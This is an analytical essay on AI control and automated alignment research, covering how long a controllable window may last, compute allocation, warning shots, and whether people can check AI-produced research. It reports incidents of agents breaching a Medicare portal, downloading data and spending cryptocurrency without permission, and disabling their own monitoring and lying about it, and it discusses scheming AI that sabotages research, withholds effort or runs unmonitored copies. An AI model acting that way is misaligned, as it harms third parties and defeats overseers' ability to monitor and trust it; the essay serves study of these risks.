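Greenblatt predicted that AI research would be fully automated, with AI able to do all of it without people, around 2030 or 2031. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that, and a forecast that relied on the lower figure would have to move earlier. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that its research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

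An estimated date for full automation helps to predict when the window will occur, but is less useful for predicting how long it will last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI will automate AI research from how fast progress will go after that. The assessment of Anthropic strongly persuaded him that automation will come sooner. It moved him only moderately toward expecting progress to then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

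The second question matters more for control. If progress keeps accelerating, developers could pass through the window in months. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. If computing power becomes a bottleneck, the window could last for years even if developers show no restraint. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding.

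To measure more directly when the window opens and closes, testers would need to record how much AI speeds up safety research and test each new model against the best available safeguards to see when those safeguards begin to fail. Better safeguards would keep the window open longer, and developers would not know exactly when it closes until they reached that point.

### Can developers choose when it ends?

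Defenders of control reply that technology need not dictate when the window closes, because it stays open until somebody builds a model that can't be controlled. Redwood thinks developers will almost certainly want wildly superintelligent AI eventually, but could wait decades to build it while weaker AI solves many problems. It thinks the main reason to hurry would be that someone else was building such a system.

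Redwood says the pressure to build sometimes comes from a rival that really is about to create a serious danger, and is sometimes political. When it is political, people who care about safety can use whatever influence they have to ask for delay. Redwood hopes they could get both spending on control and at least a few years of extra time. It considers delay somewhat harder to obtain than money or computing power, "but not much harder".

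The AI itself might help extend the window. Redwood suggests that developers could use it to evaluate risks in a way that outsiders can follow, to help enforce government policy, and to design restrictions that companies would find easier to accept, such as better methods of tracking computing power. A few months of such work could be worthwhile if it led to a year of delay.

The objection is that competitors can end the window even if one company chooses to stop. The window ends for everyone when the first developer builds uncontrollable AI, so its length depends on the least cautious of the leading companies. A careful company that stops early gains time only until a rival catches up, and the rival may be accelerating too. A two-year lead at the old pace of progress lasts only one year against a competitor whose research has doubled in speed.

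Anthropic's own statements support this objection and illustrate how a company can sincerely want a longer window yet help to shorten it. Brinsa notes that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that it will not slow down alone. In his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

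The defenders may still be right, because a company that will not stop alone may stop if its rivals have to stop as well. But the years they hope for depend on an agreement, a law or a large lead. In the illustrative case with a 30-fold speed-up, the leaders needed about 14 months of delay. A two-year lead would cover that and leave some time for the work that remains after the handover, but a six-month lead would be too short. With only a 5-fold speed-up, they needed more than five years, which is longer than any lead Redwood expected, so they would have to persuade or compel their rivals to wait.

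## Whether companies would spend the time on alignment

A long window would do little for alignment if companies used it to build better products and stronger models. Premise 4 is that they will use the AI's labor for alignment instead. Critics doubt this because control may help capability research as much as it helps alignment research, and because it may prevent the visible accidents that would push companies and governments to take alignment seriously.

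### The dual-use objection

In the discussion below John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that control researchers had mostly studied how to stop a scheming AI from causing a sudden catastrophe, and that they should study how to get useful research out of it. A commenter objected that people would use the same methods to build superintelligence, perhaps more than they used them for alignment, so the gap between AI capabilities and alignment might grow faster.

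The objection does not need capability research to gain more. If both kinds of research speed up equally, the lag stays as it is.

One commenter replied that this objection counts against anything that gives developers more options while AI is starting to speed up its own development. Another called it an argument against most alignment plans that do not include a pause at some point. It would also apply to a tool for seeing inside a model, since engineers could use the tool to improve the model. The objection is therefore not specific to control, but as the first commenter conceded, that doesn't answer it. Control's defenders in the thread also said that control is not a complete plan and is not meant to be one. Anyone who includes it in a plan still needs a reason to expect that enough of the AI's labor will go to alignment.

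A better reply is to distinguish AI that sabotages its work from AI that works honestly but produces results that are hard to check. Methods that prevent sabotage speed up capability research only if a scheming AI would otherwise have sabotaged it. Suppose that without safeguards the AI would spoil 60 percent of its alignment work and 10 percent of its capability work. Preventing all sabotage would multiply its useful alignment output by 2.5 but raise its useful capability output by only 11 percent. If it would have spoiled half of each, both outputs would double.

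This reply assumes the company would use the AI either way. The commenter could imagine scheming becoming such an obvious obstacle that companies got little research out of their AI until somebody solved it. Solving it would then make smarter AI more profitable and give companies more reason to build it. So the strength of the objection depends on what a company would do without control. If it would have trusted its AI with everything, it mainly gains protection from hidden sabotage, but if it would have held back, it can now go ahead with capability research too.

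OpenAI was closer to the second case in August 2026. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its own research systems and tested them with attacks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Inadequate safeguards were slowing capability research, and OpenAI had to improve them before resuming it. Stopping to fix the safeguards was still better than continuing without them, but the episode supports the commenter's point that control can enable companies to build stronger models.

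### Which research a scheming AI would spoil

Participants in the same discussion suggested two reasons why a scheming AI might do more damage to safety research than to capability research.

The first is motive. A scheming AI has an obvious reason to sabotage safety research, which might expose it or change its aims. But a much stronger AI could be as dangerous to the schemer as to people, so the schemer would also have a reason to hold back capability research, unless it knew how to give its successor the same aims or expected to be able to bargain with it. Preventing sabotage would then speed up capability work that the AI had been slowing down, which is bad for the lag. Such an AI might even want alignment research to succeed, so that it could align its successor with itself. One commenter could think of scenarios in both directions and saw no evidence that either was more likely.

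The second reason is that a scheming AI could get away with more sabotage in alignment research than in capability research, which has clearer metrics. If an AI secretly makes a training method worse, the benchmark scores will probably show it, but a subtle flaw in an argument about how a superintelligence would behave may go unnoticed. Methods that prevent sabotage would therefore have more of it to prevent in alignment research.

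But the lack of clear metrics also makes those methods less effective. A reviewer who struggles to tell good alignment research from bad will also struggle to notice sabotage by an AI. In the example above, if safeguards prevented only a third of the sabotage in alignment research, useful output would rise from 40 to 60 percent of what an honest AI would produce. This 1.5-fold gain is still larger than capability research would get, but much smaller than the 2.5-fold gain from preventing all the sabotage.

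Capability research has clearer metrics than alignment research, which gives it an advantage even when the AI is honest. This difference makes preventing sabotage look more valuable but the overall plan less promising.

### How companies divide their resources

If AI labor does not naturally favor alignment, companies have to direct it there. In the best-known promise to do so, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The company reportedly left that promise largely unmet before disbanding the team in 2024. Even if kept in full, the promise would have been smaller than it may have sounded, because it did not cover computing power secured later. If OpenAI's total later quadrupled, the team's share would be 5 percent.

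Companies disclose little about how they divide staff, computing power and AI labor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It put AI-driven research and development at about 12 percent.

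The 6 percent is low for a plan that depends on alignment catching up, but the figure is a rough indicator. It covers one week, and "safety work" can include more than alignment research. Some alignment research needs little computing power, so safety's share of researchers could be larger than its share of chips. The figure also comes from a period when AI was not yet transformatively useful, and a company might change its priorities once its AI could do more for alignment.

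Raising safety research's share of computing power from 6 to 20 percent would give it 3.3 times as much. If labor and computing power matter equally, as in the simple model in the previous section, safety research would go about 1.8 times as fast with the same amount of labor, or 3.3 times as fast if AI labor grew in proportion. All other research would lose only about 15 percent of its computing power.

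Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate to slow the frontier, which suggests that competition partly determines the current division. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

The extra computing power could also come from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Taking computing power from customers does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives but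 also exposes people to the dangers of each capability level for longer.

In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. Moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. If the model is right, a company could reduce the risk substantially without slowing down. But the size of the benefit depends on how much each unit of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured, and the model includes a regulator who can impose a division of computing power that companies now choose for themselves. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share for safety before knowing how well the research works has little downside, unless the safety work also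 advances capabilities.

Outsiders would need a way to check any such commitment. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use their chips and publish the totals. In their hypothetical example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power. They think the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to exploit loopholes. With stronger auditing, they think outsiders could limit the error to about 6 percent. Auditors would also have to decide whether capability research includes work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as training it to follow instructions more reliably.

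Companies have been willing to pay for control. The monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and Constantin reports that the company will not charge customers for it. Monitoring protects a company from its current models and lets it keep building, so it has a commercial use that research on aligning a future superintelligence may lack. A large safety budget could therefore go mostly to control.

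### Keeping the strongest models inside

How companies divide their resources would matter even more if they stopped selling their best models. In November, Mills reported that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere in AI research were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Companies might still offer outsiders some of the benefits through products for business, science or mathematics. Some employees said they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

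OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility also covers training and its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. It had already delayed the initial training of one recent model to improve security.

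Internal use fits the control plan well. A company could run an untrusted AI behind its safeguards, have it work on alignment, and give safety researchers computing power that customers would otherwise have used. But a model kept internal brings in little money directly, so the company would need to benefit from it in some other way, such as using it to improve the next model. Outsiders would also have less chance to study the model or notice what it was doing. If a company announced that it was keeping a model internal for safety, the public could not tell from the announcement whether the model was working on alignment or on its successor.

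### Control and warning shots

Companies might spend more on alignment after a warning shot, a visible but survivable AI incident that moves governments or companies to act. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control could make useful warning shots rarer. He described the argument as mostly a guess about what would happen.

Kulveit thinks control makes little difference if alignment research is going well. If it is going badly, he thinks control mostly prevents medium-sized accidents, leaving small incidents, which change nothing, and catastrophes too large to recover from. Without control, he thinks, governments and other institutions would still stop most of the AIs that control would have stopped, because institutions are hard for a single agent to overthrow, and the public would see the danger. If a company stops the AI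 first, it has a strong incentive to say only that its safety systems worked as designed.

Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the 50-year flood. People feel safe and build houses close to the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also cites aviation, where people knew about the underlying problems but states acted only after fatal accidents.

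One commenter objected that Kulveit would leave people unprotected now because of mistakes he expects others to make later. Kulveit answered that he was not proposing that anyone deliberately create warning shots.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood argued that control would produce more evidence of danger, because control involves looking for it. He expects a capable scheming AI to do things like run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, sabotage research or manipulate people. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice any of these, so "the choice is between catch the internal issue or catch nothing." An escape could cause a public incident, but Greenblatt thinks an escape might well go unnoticed too. He considers a useful warning shot unlikely, because the AI would have to be strong enough to escape and do obvious damage but too weak to have much chance of taking over. It would also have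 to consider escaping then a better option than waiting until it was stronger.

Kulveit expects AI systems to make more mistakes when they try to hide, and therefore expects accidents of every size. He adds that when a company catches its model misbehaving, its safety team knows about the danger but the public may not, and he doubts that any company would shut down over it. Greenblatt expects few public accidents, especially fatal ones, until it is too late for them to help.

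If accidents outside the company are so useful, Greenblatt asked, why not let anyone download and run AI that can operate on its own? He thinks this would kill many people and make it nearly impossible to slow AI development. A stronger version of Kulveit's argument, made in 2026, came close to supporting such releases. On this view, a dangerous, misaligned model is better released than kept inside a company, where it would speed up the company's research out of public view. If disasters are inevitable, the argument goes, early ones will involve weaker models and might alert people to the danger. Lowering safety standards is still immoral on this view, and the main request is for more transparency. The argument depends on the public reacting wisely, and criminals could also use the released model.

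### How people responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 partly test this dispute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. Keeping the model internal had therefore not made it safe.

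Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences of the breach minor, but the political response was substantial. He disclosed the breach at the UN General Assembly in September, and on November 10 the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator would be able to penalize companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One was to consider criminal law reform, and the review also suggested a new offense for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government was already taking a tougher line on AI before the breach, according to The News International's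 *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026), so the breach was not the only cause of the response.

In other cases that OpenAI disclosed, the reported response came mainly from OpenAI itself. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded, without permission, 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. In another, a model paid with someone else's cryptocurrency. OpenAI said it had responded to such incidents by tightening security, cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extending its monitoring.

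In two cases from early October, agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI is making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for whether models tend to evade it. The disclosure added to calls for tighter oversight, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

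This contrast supports Kulveit. An agent that removes its monitor and lies about it is arguably a more worrying sign of misalignment than one that goes too far in a search for statistics. Yet the known political response was much greater for the Medicare breach, whose victim could pass laws. One country's reaction is limited evidence, however, and governments may still act on the October cases.

But the Medicare breach also supports Greenblatt, because OpenAI discovered it in a later review of billions of agent runs. The company had recorded the breach internally by August 12 and emailed the responsible Australian agency on September 10, nearly 12 weeks after the event. The agency then took several days to confirm the weakness. Without OpenAI's review, Australia might never have known about the breach. Better safeguards in June could have prevented the breach and the political response to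 it, but the breach served as a warning only because OpenAI did the kind of monitoring that control researchers recommend.

Kulveit's prediction that companies would play down what they catch was only partly right. OpenAI's reports quote the agents' written reasoning and rate some cases as critical. But OpenAI created the disclosure page after some of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. An accident that harmed another company seems to have prompted OpenAI to be more open about the others.

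Internal evidence can also change what a company does. OpenAI paused training in August, partly because of the Hugging Face breach and partly because of internal tests of a new model, Astra, which had harmed nobody. After those tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The pause was far short of a shutdown, and Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down at the time. By mid-October, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship model.

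These responses mostly improved security, monitoring and reporting. Neither OpenAI's changes nor the announced powers of Australia's regulator would require a company to spend more of its AI labor on alignment. But a duty to report incidents quickly would weaken Kulveit's argument if it also covered attempts that safeguards had stopped, because companies could then prevent accidents without hiding how close they had come to having one. Governments would still have to act on reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt.

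## Whether people could check alignment research done by AI

Even if companies put most of their AI labor into alignment, the plan would fail if nobody could tell which results were right. Premise 5, which OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed, is that people will be able to tell. This is clearly true for some research, since mathematicians can check a proof none of them could have found. Critics doubt it is true for the research that matters most for aligning a superintelligence.

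### Wentworth's slop argument

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), John Wentworth describes AI developing in two stages. Early AI is transformatively useful and roughly as capable as a human. Superintelligence comes later, and he expects it to kill people or permanently disempower them unless somebody solves some hard technical problems first. He thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence, so he cares mainly about whether early AI really solves those problems.

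He describes what he considers the most likely path to disaster:

1. A company's alignment team asks the early AI how to align a superintelligence.
2. The AI produces slop, which looks right at first glance but is not.
3. The team cannot test the answer, because a real test would mean building a superintelligence, and a wrong answer could then kill everyone.
4. The team is also poorly placed to judge the answer by thinking about it, because all its experience is with aligning current AI.
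5. The company concludes that it has solved the problem, applies the supposed solution and lets its AI improve itself.
6. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late.

This failure doesn't require a scheming AI. An early AI could be honest, do its best, and still give a bad answer to a hard alignment question. Safeguards against a rogue agent wouldn't catch the mistake, because they are designed to stop rogue behavior. If the company relied on that answer, it could build a misaligned superintelligence even if control worked perfectly.

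Wentworth also explains why attempts to catch the mistake might fail. If the researchers ask the AI to criticize its own proposal or prove that it works, the AI may find arguments that satisfy them but have a fatal gap, because such arguments are easier to find than a solution. The AI may also flatter the researchers with clever reasons why their favorite ideas will succeed. A tool that looks inside the AI may correctly show that it is not scheming, but an honest AI can still be wrong. A researcher who invents a test to tell real solutions from slop may end up measuring something else, which Wentworth thinks is normal in fields that people do not yet understand deeply.

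In other versions of the story, the company's leaders never ask for the research, want it only for appearances, or apply a simplified version that does not work. One commenter objected that such failures would defeat any safety research, not only control. The reply was that managers and regulators can act on what researchers know much more easily when a field is deeply understood, as electrical engineering is.

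Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he still thinks that preventing a scheming AI from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worthwhile. He also wants people to study how to get useful research out of AI that is not scheming. He suggests studying this separately because he thinks it requires somewhat different techniques, so he does not offer control as a remedy for slop. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement but had not really debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

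Wentworth's story depends on the team being unable to recognize a bad answer. He gives reasons to expect this but says little about which research people can check.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to align the next model. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. If nobody finds a way to align that model, the company at least knows that it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that the assessment could look convincing and be wrong, even if no agent had tried to sabotage it.

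They divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear criterion of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets it. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criterion, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although it is difficult to write down a rule for it. The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers may not help with these, because they may all make the same mistake.

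Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capability research, where a benchmark score is often enough to judge a result. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible if it had the chance. They cannot safely give it that chance, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much this evidence reveals about the powerful model.

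Even work that looks crisp can involve such judgments. An agent that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the results. At first, people would make the most important judgments themselves. Later, agents would propose new lines of research and new measures of success, and people would act more like a funder reviewing the results of a grant. If an agent invented a flawed measure of honesty, every later project that tried to improve models on it would inherit the flaw.

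Science often recovers from poor judgment. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Being wrong for decades did little harm. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error, and people may not get a chance to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want agents that do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time.

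### How wrong solutions get through review

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose an AI proposes 100 solutions to an alignment problem and 20 of them are right. Reviewers accept 95 percent of the right solutions and 50 percent of the wrong ones. They then accept 19 right solutions and 40 wrong ones, so an accepted solution has only a 32 percent chance of being right.

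In general, the chance that an accepted solution is right is

P = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of proposals that are right, a is the share of right proposals that reviewers accept, and b is the share of wrong ones they accept.

A second review raises the chance to 47 percent if the two reviewers' errors are independent, but adds nothing if the second reviewer always agrees with the first. Real reviewers would probably fall between these cases. The middle column of the table assumes that a fifth of the wrong solutions contain an error that no reviewer can see, and that reviewers judge everything else independently.

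| Reviews passed | Independent errors | A fifth of wrong solutions fool everyone | Reviewers always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 47% | 42% | 32% |
| 7 | 96% | 47% | 32% |

Seven independent reviews would make the company fairly safe but would reject about 30 percent of correct solutions. If the reviewers share a blind spot, however, a solution accepted after seven reviews is still more likely to be wrong than right.

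Producing research faster doesn't help with this. If the AI proposes 3,000 solutions in the same time, a single round of review accepts 570 right ones and 1,200 wrong ones, so the chance that an accepted solution is right is still 32 percent. Speed is much more valuable when people can recognize success. For a crisp task, b is close to zero, so a company can generate thousands of proofs, throw away the failed ones and keep the one that works.

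Better reviewing would help a great deal. If reviewers accepted only 5 percent of the wrong solutions, an accepted solution would have an 83 percent chance of being right. But if the AI got better at making wrong solutions convincing, and reviewers accepted 90 percent of them, that chance would fall to 21 percent, hardly better than picking a solution at random.

### Combining correlated evidence

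A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing some evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers make scheming look very unlikely if they are independent, but they provide much less reassurance if they all depend on the same doubtful theory of how AI agents behave.

Papers that share an assumption can be much weaker evidence than independent papers. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the model is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent papers reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose the papers share an assumption, and that after reading them the company should still see a one-in-five chance that the assumption is wrong, which would make the papers worthless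 as evidence. The overall chance of scheming is then about 10 percent, a hundred times as high. More papers that rely on the same assumption could not bring it below 10 percent.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are hidden, and some become important only when models improve. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, that would undermine at once every paper that had ruled this out. A company could simplify its assessment by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chose them, the company would be trusting the agent's judgment about which ones matter. Forecasters and engineers who certify dangerous systems also have to combine correlated evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues think methods from those fields may help.

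### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes in alignment research to be harder to find than the mistakes people make. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

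Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and models with similar training may share many of them, so ten agents reviewing a paper could find few errors that one would miss. Agents can also produce so much research that people have to hurry through it, and a larger body of work can contain more hidden connections between results. A method for aligning a superintelligence might also depend on ideas that no human can follow, in which case people could not find the errors.

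Current models write convincing but false proofs and oversell unfinished work. People still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but that may change as the tasks become harder to check.

Defenders of automated research can reply that people would have to judge alignment research even if humans did all of it. If nobody can recognize a right answer, human researchers will not succeed either. This is a good reply to anyone who would reject research done by AI simply because it contains errors. Human researchers might also need decades that they do not have.

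But people rarely judge research by its content alone. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that a reader can evaluate a string theory textbook partly by trying to follow it and partly by considering the authors' reputations and the peer review. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may have less reason to believe this about an AI. If so, they would have to check the AI's work more thoroughly to be equally confident in it.

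### Carlsmith's answer

In an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith shares many of these worries but proposes a way to deal with them. He wants AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Such an AI could be far less capable than a superintelligence, so people would not have to start by judging work far beyond human ability.

He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they only have to check whether a number, such as a model's score at predicting text, went up. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret results and judge whether an experiment was done well, but new experiments and mathematical checks help correct them. When people need to judge conceptual research, they have neither new experiments nor mathematical checks, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. Philosophy and predictions about the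 long-term future are like this, and people have been much worse at reaching agreement in them than in the sciences.

Research can require deep thought without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, made predictions that physicists could test.

Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in other ways. In another, a model trained not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning kept cheating but hid it. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and change any part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. But other alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying dangers that no current model poses or deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that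 a new model is safe.

His strategy is to automate the normal science first and use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields, using the model and a new method of checking its work, reach the same results. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether a method helps people find the ones they had missed. They could also ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ends. In each case, somebody knows the right answer, so the experiment shows whether the method works. Once AI could do this kind of research well, it could run a huge number of these experiments and suggest methods that nobody had thought of.

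Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI as good as the top human researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that they cannot test. But he assumes that they will need such advances to get all the way to a safe superintelligence.

He also thinks that the argument from untestability proves less than it seems to. Researchers cannot safely test whether a superintelligence would take over if it could, but people often make sound predictions about situations they have not tested. Carlsmith's example is that, before he hands Bob a butcher knife, he can be confident that Bob will not stab him. Researchers may also be able to study a confined superintelligence without putting it to work, and he expects such a system to be easier to confine than one that people are using.

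This is a fair objection to the idea that only a direct test can provide evidence. But people trust Bob partly because they have long experience of how humans behave when given the power to hurt someone, and they have no such experience with superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligence could interfere with tests and that new abilities may bring new problems.

Companies have commercial reasons to work on the evaluation problem, since they also want AI to design products and cure diseases, where success can be hard to judge too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but less than he would like. A mistake in capability research usually means a failed training run, and the company can try again. If companies automate capability research before biology, they may also learn to evaluate difficult science too late to help with alignment.

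### Where the strategy could fail

Carlsmith's strategy has to get from research that people can check to research that they currently cannot. Bowkis and colleagues consider the two main ways of doing this the most promising for training agents on hard-to-supervise tasks, but they think both still have serious unsolved problems.

One approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. An AI might break a difficult question into easier ones, or two AIs might debate it in front of a human judge. Breaking up a question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and some parts will still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. A safety assessment also requires combining answers whose uncertainties are correlated, and existing methods have no good way to do that. Carlsmith is unsure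 how far these methods can go. He doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AIs debated it for them.

The other is generalization, in which developers train an AI on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill to carry over to tasks they cannot. Suppose they want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests do not measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict their results. Developers also have no direct way to check whether the skill has carried over, because they cannot grade the harder task.

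Carlsmith suggests that developers train an AI on easy problems, check how it does on somewhat harder ones that they can still grade, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they cannot grade. But an AI that has learned to be right and one that has learned to satisfy its graders may do equally well on every problem the graders can judge, and differ only on the others. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could partly address this problem. The experiments would use tasks that are hard for ordinary reviewers but easy for an expert, who can then tell whether the reviewers were fooled, though no such expert exists yet for the alignment of superintelligence.

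Researchers also cannot easily confirm an AI's claim that a proposal overlooks nothing, though they can look into a claim that it overlooks a specific danger. A safety assessment depends on the claim that nothing has been overlooked. Experiments with planted mistakes do not fully address this problem, because the experimenters know in advance what there is to find.

For the same reason, AI may be more useful for showing that a system is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. Carlsmith thinks automated research could provide evidence of danger even if it never became good enough to solve alignment. This evidence would help people decide when to stop, but not how to continue safely.

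Researchers might instead judge an AI by how it reached its answer. If they could tell that it was sincerely trying to solve the problem, they would have some reason to trust work they could not evaluate. Wentworth replies that sincere work can still be slop. He also quotes a scenario in which an advanced AI's written reasoning is as long and complicated as the records of a whole society. Nobody could read it all, and it might reveal little about the effects of the AI's work, just as a charity's staff can talk constantly about poverty among themselves while doing little to reduce it.

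The strategy also takes time, because companies would have to automate the normal science, use it to develop better checks, and then do the conceptual research, all before uncontrollable AI arrived. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen expects human oversight of automated research to break down as the research grows, and capabilities to speed up more than alignment.

If the strategy worked, it could still make a large difference. In the review example, cutting the share of wrong solutions that reviewers accept from 50 to 5 percent would raise the chance that an accepted solution is right from 32 to 83 percent. That might be good enough for choosing which experiments to run next, but not for deciding to build a superintelligence if one wrong solution could be fatal, because about one in six accepted solutions would still be wrong.

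### What scheming would change

All of these problems can arise with an AI that is doing its best. A scheming AI could also sabotage its research or withhold good work it was able to do.

Alignment research needs stricter review if the AI doing it might sabotage it. Carlsmith compares an employee who wants good performance reviews with one who secretly wants the company to fail. The first may cut corners that a reviewer is unlikely to notice, while the second may plan mistakes that stay hidden for years and do as much damage as possible. People have a good record of evaluating research in physics and biology, but they have not had to deal with many saboteurs there.

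Withheld effort is a different problem, because even a perfect reviewer can only judge the work the AI hands over. If the AI in the review example held back most of its good ideas, so that only 5 of its 100 proposals were right, an accepted solution would have a 9 percent chance of being right instead of 32 percent. Success in other fields would also be less reassuring, since a scheming AI might do honest work in biology and sabotage only alignment research.

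Carlsmith sees three broad ways to automate alignment research despite this danger:

- The AI might not scheme in the first place. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and the first AI able to do this research might be fairly similar to them. It might not need long-term goals of its own to carry out limited research tasks.
- If AI of this kind would scheme by default, researchers might be able to detect and prevent it, with help from AI that is not yet as good as the top human experts.
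- People might get good research from an AI even though it is scheming.

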